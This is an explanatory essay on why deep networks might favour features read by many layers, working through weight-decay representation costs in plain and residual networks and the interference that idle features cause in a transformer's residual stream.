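# Why deep networks favour features reused across many layers

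## What does it mean to reuse a feature across layers?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list, called its activations, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones.

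Layers far apart may need the same information. Suppose a language model has about fifty layers, and layer 5 works out that a passage is in French. Layer 6 uses this to interpret "pain" as bread, layer 20 to match an adjective to its noun, and layer 45 to favour French words as the continuation. "This text is French" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. Layer 5 is the feature's writer, layers 6, 20 and 45 are its readers, and the 39 layers between the writer and the last reader are its span. Thirty-seven of those layers don't use the information, but it must be carried past them all to reach layer 45.

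One hypothesis is that having to get past these idle layers puts a feature at a disadvantage, especially if few layers read it. Trained deep networks would therefore tend to favour features that many layers can use.

Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the French feature is an arrow in that space. The further the point lies along the arrow, the more strongly the network represents the text as French. A later layer reads the feature by measuring the point's position along the arrow. This picture is approximate, since some features may curve or spread over several directions, but most measurements of features across layers rely on it.

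### How a feature gets from one layer to another

In a plain network each layer's output replaces the output of the layer before:

x(l+1) = f(x(l))

Here x(l) denotes the activations that enter layer l, and f whatever that layer computes. If layer 6 does not reproduce the French feature in its output, the feature is lost. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the activations deep in a plain network as the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another, ignoring the nonlinear steps. The French feature has to survive every one of these multiplications. Each layer in a plain network therefore both changes the state of the computation and passes on whatever later layers still need, as *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) points out. In the example, layers 6 to 44 must all copy the feature, including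 the two that read it.

A skip connection removes most of this second job. It adds a layer's input to its output:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Applying the rule repeatedly gives the activations at any later layer L as a sum:

x(L) = x(l) + f(x(l)) + f(x(l+1)) + … + f(x(L−1))

What layer 5 adds stays in the sum at layer 45 unless a layer in between adds its negative. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks, stresses that the residual connection adds no parameters and almost no computation.

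He and colleagues tested how much it matters that skip connections copy their input unchanged. With ordinary skip connections, their 110-layer network misclassified 6.61% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When they halved the skipped signal at every block of layers, the network failed, with an error above 20%. When they also halved what the layers themselves contributed, the error was 12.35%. They then replaced the plain copy with a small learned transformation. This network could have learned to copy exactly and so match the original, but its error was 12.22%. They attributed this to difficulty in optimisation rather than to a limit on what the network could represent. They measured accuracy and did not track individual features, but the result suggests that a network may fail to learn an exact copy even when it can represent one.

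Huang and colleagues went further with DenseNet, which keeps the outputs of earlier layers separate instead of summing them. Within a block, every layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it, so no layer has to copy earlier features. On CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation, a DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters had an error rate of 4.51%, compared with 4.62% for a 1001-layer residual network with 10.2 million. This is only weak evidence that copying wastes weights, because skip connections already remove most of the copying in the residual network, and the two designs differ in depth, width and much else.

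Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use skip connections throughout. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer consists of an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, write the update in two lines, with h for the stream as it enters the layer:

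b = h + Attention(LayerNorm(h))

h′ = b + MLP(LayerNorm(b))

LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard size before each step reads it. The stream itself computes nothing. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel in which information persists until a layer deletes it. Because reading and writing are linear, they can multiply layer 5's output weights by layer 45's input weights to get "virtual weights" that link the two layers directly.

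A transformer therefore seems to need no weights to copy a feature forward, but the feature may still take up room in the residual stream, which has a fixed number of dimensions shared by all layers. Networks can store more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly (an arrangement known as superposition), so even a feature that no layer reads may interfere with others.

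### Persistence, reuse, breadth and refinement

A feature is reused across layers only if several layers use it in their computations. Detecting the French feature at several layers shows only that it persists, which features in a residual stream do by default. Finding it at forty successive layers is therefore no evidence that forty layers use it. To test whether layer 20 uses it, an experimenter can remove the French direction from the input of that layer alone and check whether the layer's output changes.

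A feature's breadth is the share of inputs on which it is active. The French feature may be active on 2% of a model's training text and still have a dozen readers. A feature that marks the start of a word is active on a large share of all text but might have only one reader, in the next layer. The definitions don't link breadth to the number of readers, so if broader features do tend to have more readers in trained networks, that is an empirical finding that needs an explanation.

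The literature does not distinguish between these terms. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, report about fifty "persistent" features in each of two small language models, but these features persist across saved copies of the model during training, not across layers. The paper also measures breadth as defined here, as the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) on which a feature is active. It connects features at different layers when they are active on overlapping sets of tokens. Such overlap is weak evidence that the later layer reads the earlier feature, because a second French detector at layer 20 would be active on the same tokens as the one at layer 5 even if layer 20 had computed it from scratch.

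"Reuse" also has an older, looser sense. *Representation Learning* (2012), a survey, counts the re-use of features among the main advantages of depth, meaning that a hierarchy can build many higher-level features from the same lower-level ones. This sense doesn't specify how far apart the layer that produces a feature and the layer that uses it are. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), the later version of the DenseNet paper, comes closer to counting the layers that use a feature, by averaging the absolute weights with which each layer reads the output of every earlier layer in its block. However, the measure applies to a layer's whole output, so it doesn't show which of that layer's features are used. More recently, a preliminary note on single features by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections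 predict whether it can steer the model's behaviour.

Finding single features at all takes a special tool, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It computes

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

where σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of z at zero, each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary item, and training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards the original h. In the SAEs of Stecher and colleagues the dictionary has 64 times as many items as the activations have dimensions, and only 32 items are active at a time. Most researchers train a separate SAE for each layer. The dictionary for layer 5 and the dictionary for layer 20 then come with no correspondence between them, and someone has to decide which items count as "the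 same" feature. Every measurement of persistence across layers inherits that decision.

A feature can survive unchanged through later layers, or those layers can refine it, meaning they adjust the existing feature instead of computing a new one. The French feature might reach layer 45 exactly as layer 5 wrote it. Or layer 12 might refine it by raising it for a passage that turns out to be French and lowering it for an English passage with a few French names. A layer has to read a feature to refine it, so a feature that is steadily refined is also being used. However, an SAE at each layer could show much the same thing whether the feature is refined or only survives.

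A feature can also survive only partially. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the research forum LessWrong, found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, grows by about 4.5% a layer between layers 5 and 41. Each layer reads a rescaled stream, so a contribution from layer 5 that stays the same size shrinks to about a fifth of its original share by layer 41 (1/1.045³⁶ ≈ 0.2). The post's preferred explanation is that new features overshadow old ones because cancelling the old ones is harder. One of the post's two investigators guessed in the comments that a model might devote a few circuits to amplifying information that much later layers need. The post did not test this, but if it is true, preserving a feature across many layers would take some weights even with skip connections.

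### The hypothesis in four links

With these terms the hypothesis becomes a chain of four claims:

1. Keeping a feature available over its span costs the network something, in weights or in room (its carrying cost).
2. A feature with few readers repays that cost poorly.
3. Training responds to the cost.
4. The features that survive are therefore broadly useful.

Some rough bookkeeping, an illustration and not a result from the literature, shows how the claims fit together. Suppose that carrying the French feature past one layer costs c, and that its readers at layers 6, 20 and 45 improve the training objective by b₆, b₂₀ and b₄₅. The feature is worth its full span only if

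b₆ + b₂₀ + b₄₅ > 39c

The network could drop the feature after layer 20 reads it, so keeping it longer must be worthwhile on its own. Keeping it through layers 20 to 44 incurs a penalty of 25c, so the benefit b₄₅ alone must exceed 25c. If layer 30 also read the feature, that would add a benefit without increasing the penalty. If c is zero, the argument implies no pressure on any feature.

Whether c is above zero is partly a mathematical question. Most training includes some form of weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In the notation of Grabocka (2017), whose lecture slides set out the standard form, the algorithm minimises the loss plus (α/2)·wᵀw, and each step of size ε becomes

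w ← w − ε(∇J + αw)

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss. Every weight shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step unless the loss pushes back, and that includes weights whose only work is copying. Theorists can then ask for the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture computes a given function, which *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) calls the representation cost. A proof that some architecture carries features at no such cost would break the weight version of the claim for that architecture. The claim about room calls for experiments. *Residual Matrix Transformers* reports that a transformer performs better when its stream grows and its computation does not, which is what one would expect if room were scarce, though it does not show that idle features are what fill the stream.

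A feature that only one layer uses may still be worth carrying across many layers, because its benefit depends on how much it reduces the loss, not on how many layers use it. If layer 45 were the only layer to use the French feature, the model would still need it to answer in French. To test whether features used by fewer layers bring less benefit, researchers would have to compare features that span the same number of layers, blocking each layer's access to a feature in turn and measuring how much the loss rises. A feature used only by the next layer doesn't have to be carried far, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect networks to avoid it.

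A penalty for carrying features across layers may not affect what a network learns. The best evidence that training responds to it would come from changing only the penalty, for instance by training the same network with several strengths of weight decay and counting the long-span features that few layers read. Even then, training might not respond as the hypothesis predicts. It could move the French detector from layer 5 to layer 44, or build a second one there. This would reduce the penalty, but features read by few layers would be as common as before, only closer to the layers that read them.

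If long-lasting features turn out to have no more readers than short-lived ones, that would be strong evidence against the whole chain of reasoning. The opposite finding would be weaker evidence for it, because a useful feature might have many readers for reasons unrelated to carrying. "Broadly useful" could mean either that a feature has many readers or that it is active on many inputs. Comparing a feature's usefulness with the weights and room it needs directly favours many readers. It favours many inputs only because copying a feature for French, say, takes the same weights whether French is common or rare, so a rare feature has less chance to be useful enough to justify them. Even that reason is doubtful for room, since an inactive feature adds nothing to the stream.

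A search of papers and research forums found no earlier statement of all four claims together, so the chain is best regarded as assembled from separate lines of work. The closest is a comment by Joseph Bloom on the LessWrong post about the growth of the stream. He proposed an idea he called "circuit economics", in which circuits (groups of weights that together carry out one computation) compete for limited weights and limited bandwidth in the stream. He predicted that networks start with valuable circuits in many layers and later come to maintain early circuits that are "valuable to many downstream circuits". But Bloom did not link the resources a circuit uses to the distance between the layer that writes to the stream and the layer that reads from it. He also offered no measurements and called the idea very speculative. Because his prediction is about change during training, it could be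 tested on copies of a model saved at different stages.

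## What does it cost in weights to carry a feature through layers that do not use it?

In a plain network, a layer that doesn't use a feature still needs weights to pass it on. For example, if a layer passes on ten activations unchanged, its weight matrix is the identity matrix, with ten ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared weights sum to 10. If later layers need only three of those activations, seven of the ones can become zeros, and the sum falls to 3. In general, copying k dimensions through one layer takes weights whose squares sum to k.

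A layer cannot make an exact copy with a smaller sum of squared weights. It might write the three features in new directions, but any matrix that preserves lengths in k perpendicular directions has squared weights that add up to at least k. Shrinking a feature in one layer and restoring it in the next doesn't help either. Halving and then doubling it takes weights of 0.5 and 2, whose squares add up to 4.25, compared with 2 for two plain copies. A feature can also pass through the nonlinear step intact. The most common one, the ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values alone, so the network only has to keep the feature's value positive.

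If the French feature has a dimension to itself, carrying it from layer 5 to layer 45 takes a squared weight of 1 in each of the 39 layers in between. If weight decay adds a penalty of α/2 times the sum of squared weights, then c, the per-layer penalty introduced earlier, is α/2. Keeping the feature through the 25 layers from 20 to 44 only for layer 45 is worthwhile only if b₄₅ exceeds 12.5α.

### The cheapest deep linear network

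A network only has to produce the right output, so it might get by with smaller weights if it lets features fade or mixes them instead of copying them exactly from layer to layer. The representation cost of a function f, written R(f), already accounts for these options, because it is the smallest sum of squared weights, ‖W‖², with which the network can compute f. *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) explains why R(f) matters for training. Minimising the loss plus a multiple of ‖W‖² over all weights is equivalent to minimising the loss plus the same multiple of R(f) over all functions the network can compute. Weight decay therefore acts as a penalty on functions, and the architecture determines how large the penalty is for each function.

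The calculation is exact for linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps and simply multiply the input by one matrix after another. Start with a network that carries a single number through L layers, multiplying it by w₁, then w₂, and so on, and suppose the output must be s times the input, with s positive. The product of the weights has to equal s. Since the average of several positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean,

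w₁² + w₂² + … + w_L² ≥ L·(w₁²·w₂²·…·w_L²)^(1/L) = L·s^(2/L)

The two sides are equal when every layer has the same weight, s^(1/L). Shrinking the number in some layers and amplifying it in others always requires more total weight.

A matrix acts on several directions at once. Its singular values s₁, s₂, … are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its input along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. Dai, Karzand and Srebro proved that the cheapest linear network handles each of these directions separately, provided its layers are wide enough. The cost of the whole matrix is then

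R = L·(s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

Depth has a large effect on this sum. Compare a matrix that has one direction of strength 4 with a matrix that has four directions of strength 1:

| Layers | One direction of strength 4 | Four directions of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 13.2 | 40 |
| 50 | 52.9 | 200 |

With a single layer, spreading the strength over many directions has the lower cost. With two layers, the cost is twice the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm), and the two matrices have the same cost. With more than two layers, the single strong direction has the lower cost, and the ratio between the costs grows with depth towards 4, the ratio of the ranks. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) adds that beyond two layers the cost is no longer convex, so a blend of two functions can have a higher cost than either of them. For example, the average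 of two maps that each use one direction may need two directions. According to the same work, the non-convexity and the dependence on depth both persist in networks with nonlinear steps.

For large L, each direction costs approximately

L·s^(2/L) ≈ L + 2·ln(s)

Of the 52.9 for the strong direction, 50 is therefore needed to carry it through 50 layers, and most of the remaining 2.9 is needed to make it four times larger. A direction of strength 0.01, which contributes 400 times less to the output, still requires 41.6. This fits the second of the hypothesis's four claims, that some features contribute little for the weights needed to carry them, because making a feature weak saves hardly any weights. However, the formula doesn't include the number of layers that read a direction, so a direction read by ten layers requires the same weights to carry as a direction read by one. Any advantage for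 the more widely read direction has to come from a larger reduction in the loss.

### Nonlinear networks and the bottleneck rank

Real networks are nonlinear, and no comparable formula exists for them. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) instead works out how large the weights must be as a plain network with ReLU-like activations becomes very deep. The answer involves two ways of counting the dimensions of a nonlinear function.

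The Jacobian of a function at a given input is the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each part of the input. The function's Jacobian rank is the largest rank this matrix reaches at any input. Its bottleneck rank is the smallest number k for which the function splits into two steps, f = h∘g, where g reduces the input to k numbers and h computes the output from those k numbers alone. (Both g and h must consist of finitely many linear pieces, as every function computed by a ReLU network does.)

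The two ranks often agree, but the bottleneck rank can be larger. For example, the function that returns every point on a circle unchanged has Jacobian rank 1, because a point on a circle can move in only one dimension. But no continuous function can turn each point on the circle into a single number from which another continuous function could recover the point, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

Jacot's theorem places the cost per layer between the two:

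Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f)/L as L grows ≤ bottleneck rank

To prove the upper bound, Jacot constructed a network whose first few layers compute g, whose last few compute h, and whose middle layers each copy k numbers. Each middle layer adds k to the weight cost, while the two ends add a fixed amount whatever the depth L. Dividing the total by L and letting L grow leaves k. For the lower bound, he used the fact that a ReLU network is linear near almost any input, so its weight cost is at least the minimum for a linear network that computes the same local map. He conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank, and proved it for functions made of a linear map between two invertible steps.

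This construction also suggests how a deep network can keep its squared weights small. If a network already computes the right function and must grow by one layer, the new layer can copy its input. This adds to the sum of squared weights an amount equal to the number of dimensions in use at that point, so the sum grows least when the layer goes where the network uses the fewest dimensions. Repeating this many times gives a network with a few high-dimensional layers at the input, a few more at the output, and many low-dimensional layers between them. Jacot offered this as an informal argument and supported it with an experiment. He trained a 13-layer network, 100 units wide, on a target function that maps 50 dimensions to 50 but has rank 4. The activations in the middle layers were approximately four-dimensional, and the nonlinear step changed almost nothing there, as one would expect if those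 layers were copying. The squared weights summed to about 6 per layer, or 78 in total. Copying four dimensions through all 13 layers would account for 52 of that.

Jacot's follow-up, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, proved a version of this shape. If a deep network's squared weights are close enough to the minimum, then in almost every layer the weight matrix has k singular values near 1 while all the others are close to zero. The theorem does not require the network to have reached the exact minimum, which makes it more relevant to real training. The same work expands the cost in powers of depth:

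R(f) = L·R₀(f) + R₁(f) + (terms that vanish as L grows)

R₀ is the limiting rank from the earlier theorem. R₁ measures how irregular the function is and is large when the function changes steeply. As depth increases, having few dimensions therefore matters more relative to being smooth.

The same work comes close to directly measuring how much weight it takes to carry a feature through extra layers. Jacot trained networks of many depths on an artificial task of rank 2, adding 0.001 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. The deeper networks ended up with middle layers of lower rank. Among networks whose middle layers had the same rank, the sum of squared weights rose linearly with depth, with a slope equal to that rank. Each additional layer in a network with a two-dimensional middle therefore added about 2 to the sum, as the copying argument predicts. Beyond 25 layers, training failed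 and every weight went to zero, which eliminates the penalty but ignores the data. A weaker penalty should in theory prevent this, but the failure shows that with enough depth the penalty can suppress even features that the task requires.

In another experiment, a 25-layer network learned to predict how a small model's loss would fall during training from the model's starting point, a long list of numbers. The answer depends on only two quantities, how far the starting point lies along a certain axis and how far it is from that axis. The network found both, and by its second hidden layer it had merged starting points that differed only by a rotation around the axis. No later layer needed the information it discarded, so the experiment does not test whether networks discard features that a few later layers use.

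#### The cost is per dimension

These theorems count dimensions, not features. A network can fit several features into one dimension if the layers at either end pack and unpack them. For any finite training set, a network could even place all the examples at different points on a line and then compute each output from the example's position. Such a function has bottleneck rank 1. Jacot showed that for a fixed training set and a large enough depth, the solution with the smallest weight norm always has approximately rank 1, even when the true function has a higher rank.

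Solutions that squeeze the data through one dimension generalise badly. As the training set grows, their outputs also have to change more steeply along that dimension, which requires larger weights. With enough data, there is a range of depths at which the true function needs smaller weights than any function squeezed through one dimension. In Jacot's experiments, gradient descent never found a solution that fitted the data with too few dimensions, but according to the follow-up work, it often kept too many.

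The cost of 1 per layer for the French feature therefore applies only if the feature has its own dimension. If it shares dimensions with other features, some of the cost moves from the layers that carry it to the layers that write and read it. Whether having few dimensions also leads to broadly useful features is a separate question.

The path of training can also produce a low-dimensional middle, so finding one does not prove that the weight penalty caused it. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) examines the start of training, when a network leaves a region near zero weights where the loss is almost flat. The direction in which it leaves has approximately rank-one weight matrices in most layers, with perhaps a few high-rank layers near the input, which matches half of Jacot's shape.

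### Do skip connections abolish the cost?

With a skip connection, a block passes every dimension through even when all its weights are zero, so the argument that each idle layer has a weight cost of k no longer holds.

Dai and colleagues studied linear residual networks as sums of paths of different lengths, since a signal can pass through many layers or skip most of them. They found that the representation cost of a map approaches that of the shortest path alone when the map's strengths are very small, and that of the longest path when they are very large. A residual network can therefore behave like a shallow network or a deep one, depending on the strength of the map it computes.

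#### Skip connections that leak

Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, studied networks that lie between the two architectures. In their Leaky ResNets each skip connection loses part of the signal:

x(l+1) = (1 − ρL̃)·x(l) + ρ·W(l)·σ(x(l))

Here σ is the ReLU, with a constant added so that the layer can shift its output, and ρ is the size of the step from one layer to the next. L̃ sets the strength of the leak. At L̃ = 0, this is an ordinary residual network. As L̃ increases, the weights have to put back more of what leaks away, and the network behaves more like a plain one. Jacot and Kaiser call L̃ the effective depth because it plays the same role as the number of layers in a plain network.

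They then took the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps and split the penalty on the weights into three parts. The first, called the cost of identity, is the sum of squared entries of the smallest weight matrix that reproduces the current activations. When no activation is negative and there is no bias, it equals the number of dimensions the activations occupy. The second measures how fast the activations change from layer to layer. The third depends only on the route the activations take, not on their speed along it, and plays little role in the analysis. The objective multiplies the first part by L̃/2 and the second by 1/(2L̃).

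The cost of change is lowest when the network moves steadily from input to output by the shortest route, while the cost of identity is lowest when the network spends most of its depth at a low-dimensional representation, even if getting there requires a detour. With a strong leak, the cost of identity dominates, and the network with the lowest total cost jumps quickly to a low-dimensional representation, changes slowly there, and then jumps quickly to the output. As the leak approaches zero, the cost of identity becomes negligible next to the cost of change, which agrees with the intuition that a full skip connection copies features without using any weights.

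To test this, Jacot and Kaiser trained 50-layer networks with leaks of different strengths. They built the target function from two random networks, one reducing 20 dimensions to 5 and the other expanding those 5 back to 20. In the middle of the trained networks, the cost of identity approached 5 and the cost of change approached zero. Both were large near the input and the output. The match was not always exact, since the number of dimensions in the middle could vary by one or two.

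A second experiment bears more directly on idle layers. Its target function went from 30 dimensions to 6, then to 3, then back to 30, and the leak was weaker (L̃ = 3). About 30% of the way through, the trained network had an intermediate number of dimensions, which Jacot and Kaiser tentatively linked to the 6 in the target. About 70% of the way through, it had three. If they are right, the network kept the extra dimensions while it needed them and then dropped them, as a network might drop the French feature after layer 20.

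Transformers do not use leaky skip connections, and the failure of He and colleagues' network with halved skip signals suggests why. But Jacot and Kaiser found that ordinary residual networks can be equivalent to leaky ones. If a network has no leak and no bias terms, dividing its activations by a factor that grows smoothly with depth, from 1 at the input to e^L̃ at the output, gives exactly the activations that the same weights would produce in a network with leak L̃. A residual network with very large outputs is therefore equivalent to a leaky network with ordinary outputs. Large outputs are common in classification, because the standard loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the outputs grow. Jacot and Kaiser infer that the effective depth of an ordinary residual network increases slowly during training.

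The effective depth may not increase very far, because it grows with the logarithm of the output scale. Outputs 20 times larger correspond to an effective depth of about 3, and an effective depth of 10 would require outputs about 22,000 times larger.

#### Full skip connections with an embedding

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, dealt with full skip connections directly. Earlier arguments that residual networks copy for free had left out two parts that real networks have: an embedding matrix, which turns the input into the first activations, and an unembedding matrix, which turns the last activations into the output. Boix-Adsera's model places a stack of linear blocks between the two. Each block adds to its input the result of multiplying that input by two matrices in turn, which is what a transformer's MLP would do without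 its nonlinear step. The cost to minimise is

½·(squared embedding weights) + ½·(squared unembedding weights) + (λ/2)·(squared block weights)

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty falls on the blocks compared with the embedding and unembedding.

Suppose the network has to pass on one direction with strength s. It can get this strength from large embedding and unembedding weights, or it can let the blocks amplify a weaker signal. If the blocks multiply the signal by e^g in total, the embedding and unembedding have to supply only s/e^g, at a cost of at least s·e^(−g). When there are very many blocks and each amplifies the signal by a tiny amount, the blocks cost λg. The total is

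s·e^(−g) + λg

If s is larger than λ, this is smallest when e^g = s/λ. Otherwise it is best not to amplify at all. The cost of the direction is therefore

- s, if s ≤ λ
- λ·(1 + ln(s/λ)), if s > λ

Boix-Adsera proved that, as in plain linear networks, the cost of a matrix is the sum of the costs of its separate directions. The two matrices compared earlier can now be priced again for an infinitely deep residual network:

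| λ | One direction of strength 4 | Four directions of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |

When λ is small, block weights are penalized less than the others, so the network keeps its embedding and unembedding small and uses the blocks for amplification. The penalty for amplification grows only with the logarithm of the strength, but it applies separately to each direction, so the four weak directions incur about three times the penalty of the single strong one. When λ is large, the penalty on the blocks is too high for the network to use them. It then reduces to an embedding followed by an unembedding, which is a two-layer linear network, and the single strong direction incurs the same penalty as the four weak ones, as in the two-layer row of the earlier table. If the same weight decay applies to every matrix, λ is 1, and the four weak directions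 incur about 1.7 times the penalty of the single strong one.

The preference for few dimensions therefore remains with skip connections, but its source changes. In a plain network, each idle layer adds to the weight penalty for every dimension it copies. In Boix-Adsera's model, the penalty depends on a direction's strength, and an idle block adds nothing. Adding blocks even lowers the penalty, because spreading the amplification over more of them requires less total weight. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for a direction of strength 1 is 0.19 with one block, 0.058 with 50 blocks and 0.056 in the limit of infinitely many blocks. In a plain linear network, the same direction adds 1 to the penalty for every layer.

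This is a serious problem for the weight version of the hypothesis's first claim. In the model, a dimension carries a penalty, but the penalty does not depend on how many layers lie between the layer that writes the dimension and the layer that reads it. Features with few readers were expected to lose out because long spans would be penalised.

The weights needed to carry a feature might still depend somewhat on span if the model amplifies it. GPT2-XL's residual stream grows fast enough that a feature would have to become almost five times larger between layers 5 and 41 to keep its share of the stream. In a linear model with two-matrix blocks, amplifying one dimension by that much takes squared weights that sum to about 3.2 over the 36 layers, compared with 36 for copying it through a plain network. This calculation is rough and assumes that the model does amplify the feature, but it suggests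 that a long span adds much less to the squared weights in a transformer than in a plain network, if it adds anything.

Boix-Adsera also extended the result to nonlinear residual networks, although only in the limit of infinite depth followed by very small λ. In that limit, the cost divided by λ·ln(1/λ) lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank, as in Jacot's theorem for plain networks. The proof constructs a low-cost network whose first blocks reduce the signal to k dimensions and whose last blocks compute the output. The blocks in between amplify the k dimensions by a factor of 1/λ, whereas the middle layers of Jacot's plain network only copy the signal. Amplification adds the same amount to the cost for every dimension, so it adds the least where the network is narrowest.

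The limit is also far from ordinary settings. At λ = 0.01, the linear formula gives a direction of strength 4 a weight penalty about 50% higher than the limiting value of λ·ln(1/λ). With uniform weight decay, λ·ln(1/λ) is zero and gives no estimate. For a transformer trained with uniform weight decay, the theory supports a moderate preference for fewer, stronger directions, but it does not show that the network minimises its bottleneck rank.

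### Does training find the cheapest weights?

All these results describe the smallest weights that compute a function, but training may not find those weights. Boix-Adsera calls the representation cost an approximation to what a network favours, because the path of optimisation also matters and may never reach the solution that minimises this cost. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) cites a proof by Razin and Cohen that, in simpler networks that factorise a matrix, what gradient descent favours cannot be explained simply as minimising a norm. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the known links between weight decay and low rank come from idealised settings.

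The theory sometimes applies even without an explicit penalty. When a plain ReLU network trains on cross-entropy, gradient descent favours solutions whose weights are small relative to the margin by which they separate the classes. In one of Jacot's classification experiments, turning weight decay on or off barely changed the boundaries between classes, but depth had a large effect. This bias towards small weights depends on homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Residual networks are not homogeneous because their skip connections do not scale with the weights. As Dai and colleagues point out, the representation cost of a residual network describes the effect of an explicit penalty, but not necessarily what gradient descent favours without one.

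The theorems also do not cover attention or normalisation, which are standard parts of a transformer, or optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. Normalisation alone can affect the rank of a network's activations, even before training starts. *Representations Have Trajectories* cites work by Daneshmand and colleagues in which the activations of deep networks with random weights collapsed to a low rank unless the networks used batch normalisation.

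Trained transformers show signs of a narrow path from input to output. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated how small changes to the residual stream at the first layer affect it at the last. They summarised this as an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that dominate the response. The effective rank was about 7 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream. In OLMo 3 7B it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end of pretraining, so most of the narrowing in that model was learned.

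An effective rank of 7 is possible even when thousands of directions pass through unchanged, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as only seven directions surviving. The measure squares the strength of each direction, so a few strongly amplified directions can outweigh all the others. If a network copied 4,095 directions perfectly and amplified one more a hundredfold, its effective rank would be only about 20. The measurement is therefore good evidence that transformers learn to amplify a few directions much more than the rest, as one would expect from Boix-Adsera's model when λ is small, but weak evidence that they discard the others.

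Fernando and Guitchounts trace the narrowing to a different cause. They split each layer's response into two parts: one that stretches, shrinks or rotates certain directions independently of each other, and one that feeds some of those directions into others. Removing the second part in the calculation, and keeping the first, raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. Most of the narrowing therefore depends on how the layers feed directions into one another. Boix-Adsera's network with the smallest weight penalty does not do this, since it amplifies each direction separately. Fernando and Guitchounts did not compare models trained with different amounts of weight decay, so their results cannot show whether a weight penalty led the models to learn this structure.

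## What does an unused feature cost in a transformer's residual stream?

Skip connections need few or no weights to carry a feature past layers that don't use it, but all those layers still read from the same vector. Once layer 5 has written the French feature into the residual stream, it is part of what layer 30 reads, even if layer 30 only uses the tense of a verb. The feature takes up room in the stream, which adds noise when layers read other features.

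A short derivation gives the size of the noise. Treat the stream x as a sum of active features, each a direction of length 1, written v_i, multiplied by a strength a_i. A layer reads the past-tense feature, with direction t and strength a_t, by taking the dot product of t with the stream:

t·x = a_t + a₁(t·v₁) + a₂(t·v₂) + … + a_n(t·v_n)

The first term is the signal, and the others come from the n other active features. Each of those other terms is zero only if its feature's direction is perpendicular to t, and in superposition the feature directions can't all be perpendicular to one another.

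Suppose the directions are random. We can rotate the coordinates so that t lies along the first axis, which makes the overlap t·v_i the first coordinate of v_i. The squares of the d coordinates of v_i sum to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square is 1/d on average. The overlap is positive as often as it is negative, so its mean is zero and its variance is 1/d. Variances of independent terms add, so n other features of strength 1 produce noise with variance n/d.

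With d = 4,096 and n = 100, the variance is 0.024 and the standard deviation about 0.16. If a layer treats any reading above 0.5 as past tense, noise alone has to reach 3.2 standard deviations to cause a false reading. The table shows what happens if the network removes idle features from the 100, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

| Idle features removed | Standard deviation of the noise | False readings per million |
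|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 690 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 650 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 370 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 3 |

Removing half the features lowers the standard deviation of the interference by less than a third, but it makes false readings over 200 times rarer. Removing a single feature makes them only about 5% rarer. But an unused feature interferes with every component that reads the stream in every layer it passes through, so the total capacity it takes up grows with each layer.

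Only features that are active on the current input count towards n, so the French feature adds no noise to English text. A feature that is twice as strong adds four times the variance.

### Learned directions are not random

Training can produce less interference than random directions would. It can give nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, and let features that never occur together overlap. A layer can also tilt the direction along which it reads a feature away from the strongest sources of interference, although it then picks up a little less of the feature. A feature that is always active at the same strength shifts a given reading by the same amount on every input, so a constant in the next layer can subtract it.

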